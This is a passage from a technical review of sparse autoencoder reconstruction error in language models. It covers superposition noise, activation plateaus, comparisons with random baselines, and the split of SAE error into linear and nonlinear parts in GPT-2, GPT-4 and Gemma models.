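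Overlap can also stop an encoder from firing when it should. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had a closely matching dictionary direction that never fired when the feature was present. In a poor SAE, 17 did. Bal traces some of these failures to features stored in opposite directions, which an encoder that passes only positive scores can confuse, and finds that better training does not remove these failures. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, 1 of the 7 features that Bal could match failed in the same way, but 7 features are too few to estimate a rate.

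When the network itself uses a false score, it adds noise to the activation. Suppose a layer reads all the features in the example above and writes each score along a new random direction. Without a threshold, the part written from false scores would have a squared length of about 274, compared with 60 for the active features, so most of the layer's output would be noise.

Now suppose the layer outputs 0 for scores below 0.4, 1 for scores above 0.6, and a value in between for the rest. Two ReLUs can compute this function. Nearly every active feature then has an output of exactly 1. About 16 inactive features also have nonzero outputs, which average 0.18. Together these wrong outputs have a squared length of about 1, or 1.6% of the squared length from the active features.

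The wrong outputs are now part of the next activation. A following layer with the same rule would respond to a feature written at 0.18 only about 4% of the time. An SAE would often omit it too, because including it lowers the squared error by only 0.03, which may be less than the sparsity penalty. In that case the SAE and the next layer discard the same small amounts, which are noise the network tolerates. In Engels and colleagues' equation this noise belongs to the dense remainder, since these features are not really active.

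This explains how tolerated noise could get into SAE error, but not how much does. The 1.6% is far less than the quarter of the variance that the layer 12 SAE leaves out. Noise could accumulate because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, but the total would depend on how many features each layer recomputes and how much noise that adds.

### How much noise a network can remove

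Small errors can grow large over many layers. An error of 0.01 that doubled at every layer would reach 0.64 after six. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in networks that compute logical functions of on/off features. In its basic example, the network computes whether each pair of features is active together. Each neuron detects whether at least two features in a random subset are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair gives the answer for that pair, with some interference from other features.

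Chaining layers that compute in superposition can make the error grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each computing layer. It receives features with a small amount of interference and outputs the same features with much less. This works for up to about d^1.5 features in d dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, and lets very deep networks compute correctly on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

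Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, remove the noise completely in a similar setting. One of their tasks is to rearrange m on/off features, listed in a vector y, while they remain compressed in n neurons. If C compresses the features, D approximately decompresses them and P rearranges them, one linear step turns x = Cy into

CPDx = CPy + CPe, where e = DCy − y

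Here CPy is the correct new vector, e is the list of false scores, and CPe is the noise those scores leave in the new vector. With enough neurons, on the order of √m log m, the noise stays below 1/4 in every entry. A few ReLU steps then set values below 1/2 to exactly 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1, so no error passes to the next stage.

Adler and Shavit also prove that, for the tasks they study, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although they could store exponentially many. For 3,584 neurons, n²/log n is roughly a million and d^1.5 is about 215,000. Neither figure predicts a real model's capacity, because the formulas omit unknown constants and, for d^1.5, logarithmic factors. But the results show that a network can in principle compute with far more features than it has dimensions and still keep the noise under control.

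Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a single layer needs to compute every pair of features from random directions. The number depends on what counts as success. When active features are very rare, getting every output right with high probability takes half as many dimensions as driving the average number of errors to zero. The two differ because errors tend to occur together. If one inactive feature gets a high false score, every pair that combines it with an active feature can come out wrong.

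For 60 active and 16,384 inactive features, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 6,000 to 10,000 dimensions, depending on whether one applies their adjustment for finite sizes. A vector of 3,584 entries would therefore be too small for a layer to compute all 135 million pairs without error, though a real network presumably needs only a small fraction of them.

All these results concern idealised features. Adler and Shavit's construction assumes very few active features, and extending it to v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that includes 2^v. With 60 active features, 2^v is about 10^18, so the construction gives no useful guarantee. Hänni and colleagues list on/off features and sparsity among their assumptions, and they acknowledge that their picture of neural computation might be "thoroughly confused".

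The restriction to on/off features matters most for SAE error. Rounding a score of 0.87 to 1 removes interference only if the true strength is always 0 or 1. If strength carries information, the true strength could be 0.87, or it could be 1 with interference lowering the score, and a threshold cannot separate the two cases. The methods in these proofs would remove false activations of graded features but leave errors in their strengths. Later layers would have to either be insensitive to those errors or compute with slightly wrong values.

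### Evidence that trained networks filter noise

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Hänni and colleagues partly ease this concern by proving that wide networks with random weights already make the pairwise functions readable. Their result also means that a researcher could read many functions from an activation that no later layer uses. Successfully decoding information from SAE error therefore would not show that the network uses the error.

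Evidence from small trained networks is mixed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute about a network with 50 neurons trained to compute 100 sparse features. Bhagat and colleagues argued that the network, when trained on squared error, mostly exploits a quirk of the task rather than computing in superposition. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, did produce a network that computes in superposition. Whether a network learns to manage interference can therefore depend on the training objective.

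In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested a prediction of the theory on language models. A network that filters interference should respond more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push spread over several. They built candidate directions by contrasting prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed early activations along each direction in a pair, and along mixtures of the two, until activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount.

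An exponent p summarises the result. If only the overall size of a push matters, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction, p is 2. If each direction has its own independent threshold, p is infinite, and an even mixture of two directions has to be 41% larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect. The median for the contrastive directions in Gemma 2 9B was 2.30, so an even mixture has to be about 5% larger. Frequently active dictionary directions from a Gemma Scope SAE had a median of 2.19, while random directions stayed close to 2. The result for contrastive directions held in five other models.

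The effect is small, but imperfect directions would shrink it. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that only partly matched them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the effect may instead arise because models have learned a general robustness to small changes, or because they pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones without treating features separately. The experiment supports the idea that language models filter some disturbances, but it did not test SAE error.

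In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found threshold-like behaviour in a network that reconstructs 3D shapes. When they gradually removed a feature, the damage to the shape typically stayed small, rose steeply around a particular point and then levelled off. These points clustered midway between on and off for features with a large effect on the shape, and in two groups on either side of the middle for minor features. They suggest that training shifts interference onto the features that matter least, which would make much of the noise harmless. However, they inferred this shift from the positions of the points and did not measure the interference itself.

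### When interference is useful

The calculations so far treat false scores as random, which is reasonable only if features are unrelated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that overlaps between related features can help a network. They trained autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raised the score for "Christmas". This interference made the reconstruction more accurate on average because the two words often do appear together.

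This arrangement was more common when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. It also produced clusters of related words and a circle of months, both of which researchers have found in language models. The autoencoders still used ReLUs to suppress false activations, so filtering and useful interference can occur in the same network. But these small models were trained only to reproduce word lists, and a language model with similar geometry may not use the overlaps in the same way.

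If it does, some small outputs that look like noise would be reasonable guesses. A layer that responds to "December" by writing a small amount of "Christmas" is acting on interference, just like the layer in the random example. An SAE might omit this amount because it is small, and anyone checking the text would find no mention of Christmas. But if later layers combined it with other weak evidence to predict the next word, the omitted part would be functional error.

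## SAE error compared with random error of the same size in GPT-2

If the network tolerates most SAE error, deleting it should do no more harm than adding an equal amount of random noise. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee made this comparison in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, and found that deleting the SAE error did several times more harm. Later experiments traced much of the difference to the kind of noise he had used.

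### Gurnee's comparison

Gurnee used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one for each layer. Each had 32 times as many dictionary features as the stream has dimensions. Gurnee ran the model on 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens. At one layer at a time, he replaced every activation x with either its reconstruction Sae(x) or a random point at the same distance. If the SAE error has length ε, the random point is

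x + εu, where u is a random direction of length one

Both replacements move the activation equally far, so any difference in their effect must come from the direction. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random point and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so a few extreme tokens do not explain the result. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap there because replacing one sublayer's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

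One possible explanation was that an SAE makes similar errors on neighbouring tokens, which add up in later layers, while independent random errors partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation only at token 32 in 16,000 passages. All the KL values fell, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random point at that token. The same was true at the next token, except at layer 11.

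He also checked whether the damage came from shrinkage, meaning that the reconstruction is shorter than x. When he gave x the length of its reconstruction but kept its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the full length of x made the damage slightly worse. Stretching doesn't help because it can move the reconstruction farther from x. If x has length 1 and the reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, the squared error is smallest, at 0.19, when the reconstruction has length 0.9, and rises to 0.20 at length 1.

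*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found a similar pattern in the Pythia models. For small displacements, changing an activation's direction raised the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing its length. But changing the length harmed subject-verb agreement more, and other model families behaved differently. Shrinkage could therefore matter for some tasks even though it barely affects the average KL divergence.

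The ratio also varies a lot between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, and many others did far more. He found no obvious pattern in the worst tokens. Rare tokens were no worse than common ones, but a token with a large gap between reconstruction and random error at one layer tended to have a large gap at others.

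### Missing information or a sensitive direction

We would expect this kind of gap if the part of x missing from the reconstruction contains features that later layers use. The reconstruction would then remove that information, while the random point would keep it and add only a little to any one feature.

The same gap could also appear if the reconstruction moves x in a direction the network is sensitive to, regardless of what the SAE left out. For instance, the SAE could introduce this kind of error by wrongly activating a feature that later layers use.

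Even an error with random content could produce the gap. For a small error, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Σ hᵢeᵢ²

where eᵢ is the amount of error along the i-th of a suitable set of directions at right angles, and hᵢ is the output's sensitivity to that direction. Noise that is equally likely to point in any direction is called isotropic, and on average it spreads its squared length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. An error of the same length does more harm if more of it lies in the sensitive directions.

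Suppose that activations vary within only s of the 768 dimensions, and that the output is equally sensitive to all of these and unaffected by the rest. The SAE error then lies within the s dimensions, because the activation and its reconstruction both do. Isotropic noise puts only s/768 of its squared length there, so the SAE error causes 768/s times as much KL divergence as the noise. The ratio is 2.2 if s is about 349 and 4.5 if s is about 171. Gurnee suggested a version of this explanation. Real activations do not fit exactly into a subspace, but they vary much more in some directions than in others.

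### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel reported in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (July 2024) that GPT-2 small tolerates quite large random changes to its activations. They were testing the theory that a network computing in superposition must correct small errors. They ran 10-token passages through the model, took the last token's activation near the start of the model, and turned it towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed.

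The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. This flat stretch is called an activation plateau. When the starting point was instead a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the KL divergence rose immediately. The tolerance therefore seems specific to activations the model produces.

A turn of 40° moves an activation by about 68% of its length. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 is only 26° away from the original. If the plateau were equally wide in all directions, many SAE errors would do almost no harm.

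The theory predicts that a push concentrated on a few features will end the plateau sooner than a random push, because a random push in 768 dimensions typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by pushing activations towards those from unrelated text, and the plateau ended sooner than when they pushed towards random vectors. Such "sensitive directions" could explain Gurnee's result if SAE error is concentrated on a few features.

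A commenter objected that none of this requires superposition, because a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its output should be stable around real activations. Heimersheim agreed that the results could not show whether the model uses superposition. But he said the objection does not explain how the model stays stable, and he thought some form of error correction was still needed.

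Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect to the MLP sublayers. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually blended the first prompt's early activation in GPT-2 Large into the second's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt and then switched abruptly. For others, it changed steadily. The plateaus in the first group became flatter with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed them completely, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

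These stable regions also appear much larger than the regions where an MLP is exactly linear, according to *Characterizing stable regions* (2024). So the plateaus do not occur only because small changes leave the same neurons switched on.

### A fairer baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the test of sensitive directions. Moving x a fraction α of the way towards another activation y gives

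x + α(y − x) = (1 − α)x + αy

Moving an activation x toward another activation y removes part of x as well as adding part of y, and the removal alone could account for much of the effect. Lee and Heimersheim instead took two unrelated activations, y and z, and pushed x along the direction y − z. They tried this with real activations and with random vectors that had the same mean and covariance.

Pushes that removed part of x changed the output more than pushes that did not. Once Lee and Heimersheim eliminated this difference, real activations and matched random vectors gave almost the same result. In a note later added to the earlier report, Heimersheim wrote that he was less confident in the sensitive directions, but he did not withdraw the finding about plateaus.

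Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's experiment on about 2 million tokens. They confirmed that the reconstruction does much more harm than isotropic noise, but most of the gap disappeared when they used the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values caused nearly the same average KL divergence as the matched random vectors. At other layers, the reconstruction sometimes did more harm than these vectors and sometimes less. They could not say whether this variation came from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves.

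At layer 6 they also moved the activation x towards its reconstruction in small steps and continued past it. The KL divergence was flat at first and then rose more steadily. The curve was close to that of the matched random vectors for conventional SAEs, but not for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output. The model therefore tolerates small SAE errors, as it does other small changes.

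In the same test, error from sparser conventional SAEs did more harm over the same distance. This could be because a sparser SAE leaves out more of what the network uses, or because its error lies more in the directions along which activations vary most. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What equal damage implies

The new baseline makes SAE error look less unusual, but it doesn't show that the error is harmless noise. If activations are sums of features, then so is the difference between two of them:

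y − z ≈ Σ (wᵢ(y) − wᵢ(z))yᵢ

where yᵢ is the direction of a feature and wᵢ(y) is its strength in the activation y. Pushing x along y − z adds features that do not belong there and subtracts others. An SAE error made entirely of absent features could do the same amount of harm.

SAE error could have a larger effect than isotropic noise of the same size because it contains missing features, or because it is noise that varies in the same directions as real activations. The matched random vectors vary in those directions, and they had almost the same effect as differences between real activations, although they were not built from features. Isotropic noise is therefore the wrong baseline for SAE error. The matched vectors are a better one, but comparing SAE error with them still does not distinguish missing features from noise.

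Removing something from x also differs from adding something foreign to it. Lee and Heimersheim cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in which removing a dictionary feature had a much greater effect than doubling it. If SAE error consisted of features like these, deleting it should do more harm than adding an unrelated vector of the same length, but at layer 6 it does not. This is evidence against the error being mainly functional, but it is weak because the features an SAE misses may be fainter than the ones it finds.

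### Combinations of features

Plateaus can also test whether an activation is just a collection of independent dictionary features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) builds artificial activations from the dictionary of a GPT-2 SAE. One version replaces each active feature with another that fires about as often. A more structured version also matches how similar each feature's direction is to that of the strongest feature.

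They first pushed real activations towards each kind of target and recorded the distance at which the model's final activation changed fastest. The last column of the table shows how much the distribution of these distances differs from the distribution for real targets, where 0 means the two are identical.

| Target | Average distance | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 |
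| Structured combination | 21.7 | 0.11 |
| Simple combination | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Random vector | 26.2 | 0.45 |

The structured combinations came close to real activations. But each push also removed part of the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies to these figures too.

In a second test, Giglemiani and colleagues started from the artificial activations and pushed them all towards random vectors. The artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones, though the structured combinations came closer than the simple ones. In a separate check, the SAE error, which the artificial activations lack, contributed very little to the plateaus. The difference seems to lie in which features occur together and in what proportions. A list of features can therefore leave out something that affects how the network treats an activation, even where the SAE error hardly matters.

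### Tests on newer models

*Finding features in transformers* (2026) has since found plateaus in three newer models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, using differences between real activations as its random directions. The plateaus ended much sooner along directions that contrast two concepts, such as English and Mandarin text, than along random ones. Dictionary features mostly behaved like random directions.

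This does not contradict Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's finding that Gemma 2 9B is especially sensitive to dictionary features. They compared pushes along one direction with pushes spread over two, not dictionary features with random directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's measure does not reliably detect features. When they searched for directions that scored highly on it, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A strong response to SAE error would therefore not prove that the error contains features. Both studies extend the findings about plateaus to newer models, but neither repeats Gurnee's comparison, because neither pushed activations along the SAE error.

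### How much damage the error does in total

Comparisons with noise show whether SAE error is unusually harmful for its size, but not how much harm it does overall. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured the overall harm for a TopK SAE with 16 million features, which they trained on GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. Inserting the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

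The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered. The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as training compute, C, increases. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^−0.05 and that a model has a loss of 2, which zero ablation raises to 12. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss of 2.24. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.24 would score 1 − 0.24/10, or about 98%. An SAE that raised it as much as a 99% cut in compute would still score about 95%.

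A given increase in loss is also much more serious in a strong model, which starts from a lower loss, than in a weak one. Under the same assumption, a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to dividing the compute by about 8, while a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to dividing it by about 300.

Researchers still treat high loss recovered as evidence that an SAE preserves a model's behaviour. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B that explain about 78% of the variance and recover about 98% of the loss, and concludes that the reconstructions preserve the model's predictive behaviour. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovered almost the same share of the loss. The equivalent reduction in compute could be larger or smaller for the Llama model than for GPT-4, because it depends on each model's zero-ablation loss and on how loss falls with compute in its model family.

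A high score does not mean that an SAE's dictionary is right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained ReLU SAEs with versions whose dictionary directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. The restricted SAEs came close to the fully trained ones on loss and KL divergence, and sometimes did better.

The compute measure requires a reliable curve relating loss to compute for similar models, which outside researchers often lack. A figure of 10% also does not mean that the SAE captures a tenth of what GPT-4 computes, because a small part of a large model might be enough to predict most common tokens. Gao and colleagues show that inserting the reconstruction does serious damage, but wrong coefficients and falsely active features contribute to that damage along with omissions.

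Their results for GPT-2 small also show that the damage depends on what an SAE gets wrong as well as how much. At the same L0 and squared error, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs of other designs.

Tests on specific tasks can show where reconstruction hurts performance. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested the SAEs that Gurnee used on 1,000 passages from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must predict a particular word. GPT-2 small got 26.6% right with its own activations. Reconstructions at early layers hardly changed accuracy, but those at late layers lowered it appreciably. Reconstructions at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower at layer 11. On some passages, the reconstruction made the correct word more likely.

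Bloom trained the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens. On longer passages, their squared error and the damage to the model's predictions rose sharply, especially at early layers. GPT-2 small can handle 1,024 tokens, so much of this extra damage probably comes from how Bloom trained the SAEs. Gurnee's sequences were only 128 tokens long, so this problem does not explain the gap he found.

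## Splitting SAE error into linearly predictable and unpredictable parts

Comparing SAE error with noise of the same size cannot separate the features an SAE misses from the mistakes it makes. Engels and colleagues instead measured how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation. They started from Gao and colleagues' finding that SAE error falls as the dictionary grows but seems to level off above zero. This was puzzling because a large enough dictionary should remove all of the error if it consisted only of features the dictionary had not learned.

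### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their FVU, where n is the number of dictionary features and k is the number active on each token:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second depends only on k. With 60 active features, the first term falls by about 12% each time n doubles and reaches about 0.08 at 16 million features. The second term stays at 0.19. By this formula, about 70% of the error at that size would remain no matter how large the dictionary became.

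Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor, and suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise. Noise would produce a floor because a larger dictionary reconstructs it only slightly better. In 3,584 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions captures about 0.4% of a noise vector's squared length on average, and the closest of a million captures about 0.7%.

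The floor cannot hold for every dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large one could reconstruct any activation with a single active feature, because it would have a direction for every activation. The formula applies to dictionary sizes that people can train. It also gives a lower floor when more features may be active, with 0.18 for k = 128 compared with 0.20 for k = 32.

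### Three regressions

Engels and colleagues studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of the remaining activations and tested it on the other 97,000 or so, so that a regression with thousands of inputs could not score well by overfitting. They scored each regression by R², the share of the target's variance that its predictions explain.

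One regression predicts the size of the error on each token. It finds the vector a that gives the best fit to

a · x ≈ ‖SaeError(x)‖²

Engels and colleagues report R² values between 70% and 95%, with the lowest values in the first few and last few layers. In most layers of Gemma 2 9B, the activation was a much better predictor of the size of the error than the token's identity, the model's loss, the length of the activation or the number of active features. The token's identity did better only in the first few layers.

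This is surprising because the squared length of a vector is not a linear function of it. But it can become linear if the error is a sum of features. Suppose these features are at right angles and each is either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of the error is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, and the vector a = Σ sᵢyᵢ gives exactly that sum. Variable strengths make the prediction less accurate. For independent strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the formula that Engels and colleagues derive gives a correlation of 6/√44, or 0.90, which is an R² of 0.82. (They print 6/√66, or 0.73, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

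They conclude that the error mostly consists of features the SAE has not learned. A high R² is consistent with this conclusion but does not prove it. If the error were pure noise that was larger on computer code than on prose, a single direction that marks code would still predict its size.

A more demanding regression predicts the whole error vector. It finds the matrix b that gives the best fit to

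bx ≈ SaeError(x)

Here R² ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs, layers and models, and was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features. Shrinkage cannot explain most of this result. If b were only undoing shrinkage, the predicted error would point in roughly the same direction as x, because that is the error a too-short reconstruction leaves. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between the predicted error and x.

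The last regression predicts a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on the same token by a single number, c. The predictions were good, though they got worse as the difference in size between the two SAEs grew. Larger SAEs therefore mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. This would happen if part of the error did not depend on dictionary size, but it would also happen if some tokens had more active features and were harder for every SAE.

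### Linear and nonlinear error

The vector regression divides the error into two parts:

LinearError(x) = bx

NonlinearError(x) = SaeError(x) − bx

Linear error is the part of the SAE error that the best linear map predicts from the activation, and nonlinear error is the rest. The regressions also include a fixed offset, which the formulas omit. A direction missing from the dictionary can produce purely linear error. In the earlier example with four directions, the SAE lacked both the feature y2 and the unread noise y4. The error along each of these directions always equals x's component along that direction, so a linear map predicts both errors exactly.

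An SAE's sparsity rule tends to produce nonlinear error. Suppose a feature has strength 0, 0.3 or 3, each equally often, and the SAE drops it at 0.3 but reconstructs it perfectly at 3. The error along the feature's direction is 0, 0.3 and 0, respectively. The best straight-line fit to these points explains only 18% of the variance in the error, so the other 82% counts as nonlinear.

Engels and colleagues define the nonlinear FVU as the fraction of variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction:

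FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, Sae(x) + bx)

Least-squares regression makes the two parts of the error uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total error variance. An SAE with an FVU of 0.30 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.12 therefore has a linear FVU of 0.18.

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. Larger dictionaries reduced almost only the linear error. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern on individual tokens. The size of a small SAE's nonlinear error also helped predict a larger SAE's error, though using it reduced the unexplained variance by at most 5%.

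### The split in one layer of Gemma 2 9B

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted curves to seven SAEs with about 60 active features each and between 16,384 and about a million dictionary features. With W for the number of dictionary features, the curves are

total FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

nonlinear FVU = 0.122

Only the term containing W shrinks. Engels and colleagues attribute this term to absent features and count it as part of the linear error. The table gives the values derived from the curves.

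| Dictionary features | Total FVU | Linear error that shrinks | Linear error that stays | Nonlinear error | Nonlinear share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 39% |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 49% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 56% |
| Limit of the curve | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 66% |

These percentages are approximate. Engels and colleagues describe the two parts as about equal for an SAE with 16,384 features, where the curves give 39% and 61%. That is a ratio of about 0.8 to 1 in length rather than squared length.

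The last row is much less certain than the others because it extrapolates far beyond the SAEs in the experiment. According to the curve, an SAE would need about 47 million features to come within 0.01 of the floor. A curve with no floor, proportional to W^(−0.084), would give the same FVU at both ends of the measured range and differ by only about 0.01 in the middle. The evidence for a floor in Gemma is therefore a small bend in the curve. The GPT-4 results strengthen the case, because Gao and colleagues found that including a floor substantially improved their fits.

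### Whether massive activations distort the figures

FVU gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more, so a single dominant direction can hide errors in all the others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this often happens. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the vector at a few token positions. As a result, most of the variance can lie along one direction, called the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct this direction almost perfectly and so achieve a very low FVU. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the FVU for everything else is higher by a factor of about

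1 / (1 − w)

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen 2.5 7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the first component. The effect is much smaller for public SAEs like those Engels and colleagues used. Delisle and Tan report a factor of 1.25 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 1.56 for layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, which is adjacent to the layer in the table above. At the other Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 layers they tested, the factor was between 1.02 and 1.06.

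If layer 20 has the same factor as layer 21, then outside the first component the floor rises from 0.186 to about 0.29, and the nonlinear FVU rises from 0.122 to about 0.19. The real correction may be smaller because of two choices in the original experiment. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens, including the special token at the start of a passage, where massive activations are common. They also averaged R² over the entries of the vector, so entries that vary a lot get no extra weight.

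Leaving out the first component should hardly change the split between linear and nonlinear error. In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, error along that component made up less than 0.3% of the total. The linear and nonlinear parts are uncorrelated, so neither can have more variance along the component than the whole error has. Leaving it out would therefore raise both FVUs by nearly the same factor, and nonlinear error would still be about 39% of the total for the smallest dictionary.

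### What the two parts might contain

Engels and colleagues divide SAE error into absent features, dense content and introduced error. They propose that linear error consists mostly of absent features and dense content, and that nonlinear error is mostly introduced by the SAE. If so, dense content at layer 20 would account for about 0.064 of the variance and introduced error for about 0.122.

The argument by Engels and colleagues relies on two assumptions. First, absent features and dense content must be at right angles to the features the SAE has learned, so that a linear map can pick them out. Second, a linear map must be unable to predict introduced error, on the grounds that the SAE's sparsity rule is nonlinear. The second assumption is only partly true. If an SAE made every coefficient 10% too small, the error would be a fixed fraction of the correct reconstruction, and a linear map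 could predict much of it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that any such error would inflate their estimate of dense content.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) provides some support for the claim about absent features. It compares the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained only on clinical text, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. The specialised SAEs left less error, and a linear map predicted a smaller share of that error. Both results would be expected if general-purpose SAEs lack many clinical features that the specialised ones have learned.

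Engels and colleagues also tested their interpretation on synthetic data. They needed activations with known features, so they used an SAE's reconstructions as synthetic activations. Each reconstruction is a sparse sum of known directions, which probably overlap and occur together much as true features do. They then passed these activations back through the SAE and simulated each kind of error. They switched off some dictionary features to simulate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the synthetic activations to simulate dense content, and added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output to simulate introduced error.

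They then used curves like those for layer 20 to estimate the amounts of dense content and of introduced error, and compared these estimates with the noise they had added. The table shows the correlations.

| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense content | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-in activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

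The method therefore distinguishes the two kinds of noise well in this setting. But the simulation assumes that introduced error can't be predicted from the activation, because it represents that error as random noise added to the output. An SAE's real errors depend entirely on the activation. A high correlation also shows only that the estimate rises and falls with the true amount. An estimate that was always double the true amount would still have a correlation of 1.

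### Why the test failed on random vectors

The same method did not work when Engels and colleagues built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. They added no noise and left some of the directions out of the reconstruction, so all of the error came from missing features and the nonlinear FVU should have been zero. Instead, it followed a parabola as they removed more features, peaking in the middle of the range. They suggest that random directions lack some of the structure of real features.

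A short calculation gives a more specific reason. Suppose absent features account for a share f of the variance and are independent of the features in the dictionary, but spread evenly over the same directions. In every direction, a share f of the variation in x then comes from absent features. The best linear prediction of the error is simply fx, which explains a share f of it. This gives

linear FVU = f²

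nonlinear FVU = f(1 − f)

If f is 0.2, the linear map predicts only 20% of the error. The other 80% counts as nonlinear, even though the SAE has made no mistakes and the error consists entirely of absent features. The expression f(1 − f) is also a parabola that peaks at f = 0.5, which matches the shape in the failed test.

Real models may have the same problem, because features in superposition share directions. Still, Gemma's error does not look like the result of evenly spread absent features. If it were, an FVU of 0.311 would give an R² of 31%, but the fitted curves imply 61%. The nonlinear FVU would also fall from 0.21 to 0.17 between the smallest and largest dictionaries, but it stayed near 0.122. Finally, the predicted error would point in exactly the same direction as x, whereas the measured cosine similarity was about 0.5.

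Many absent features in Gemma therefore seem to have directions that overlap little with those of the learned features. But the comparison doesn't rule out that other absent features overlap heavily with learned ones, and these would still contribute to the 0.122 that Engels and colleagues attribute mainly to the SAE.

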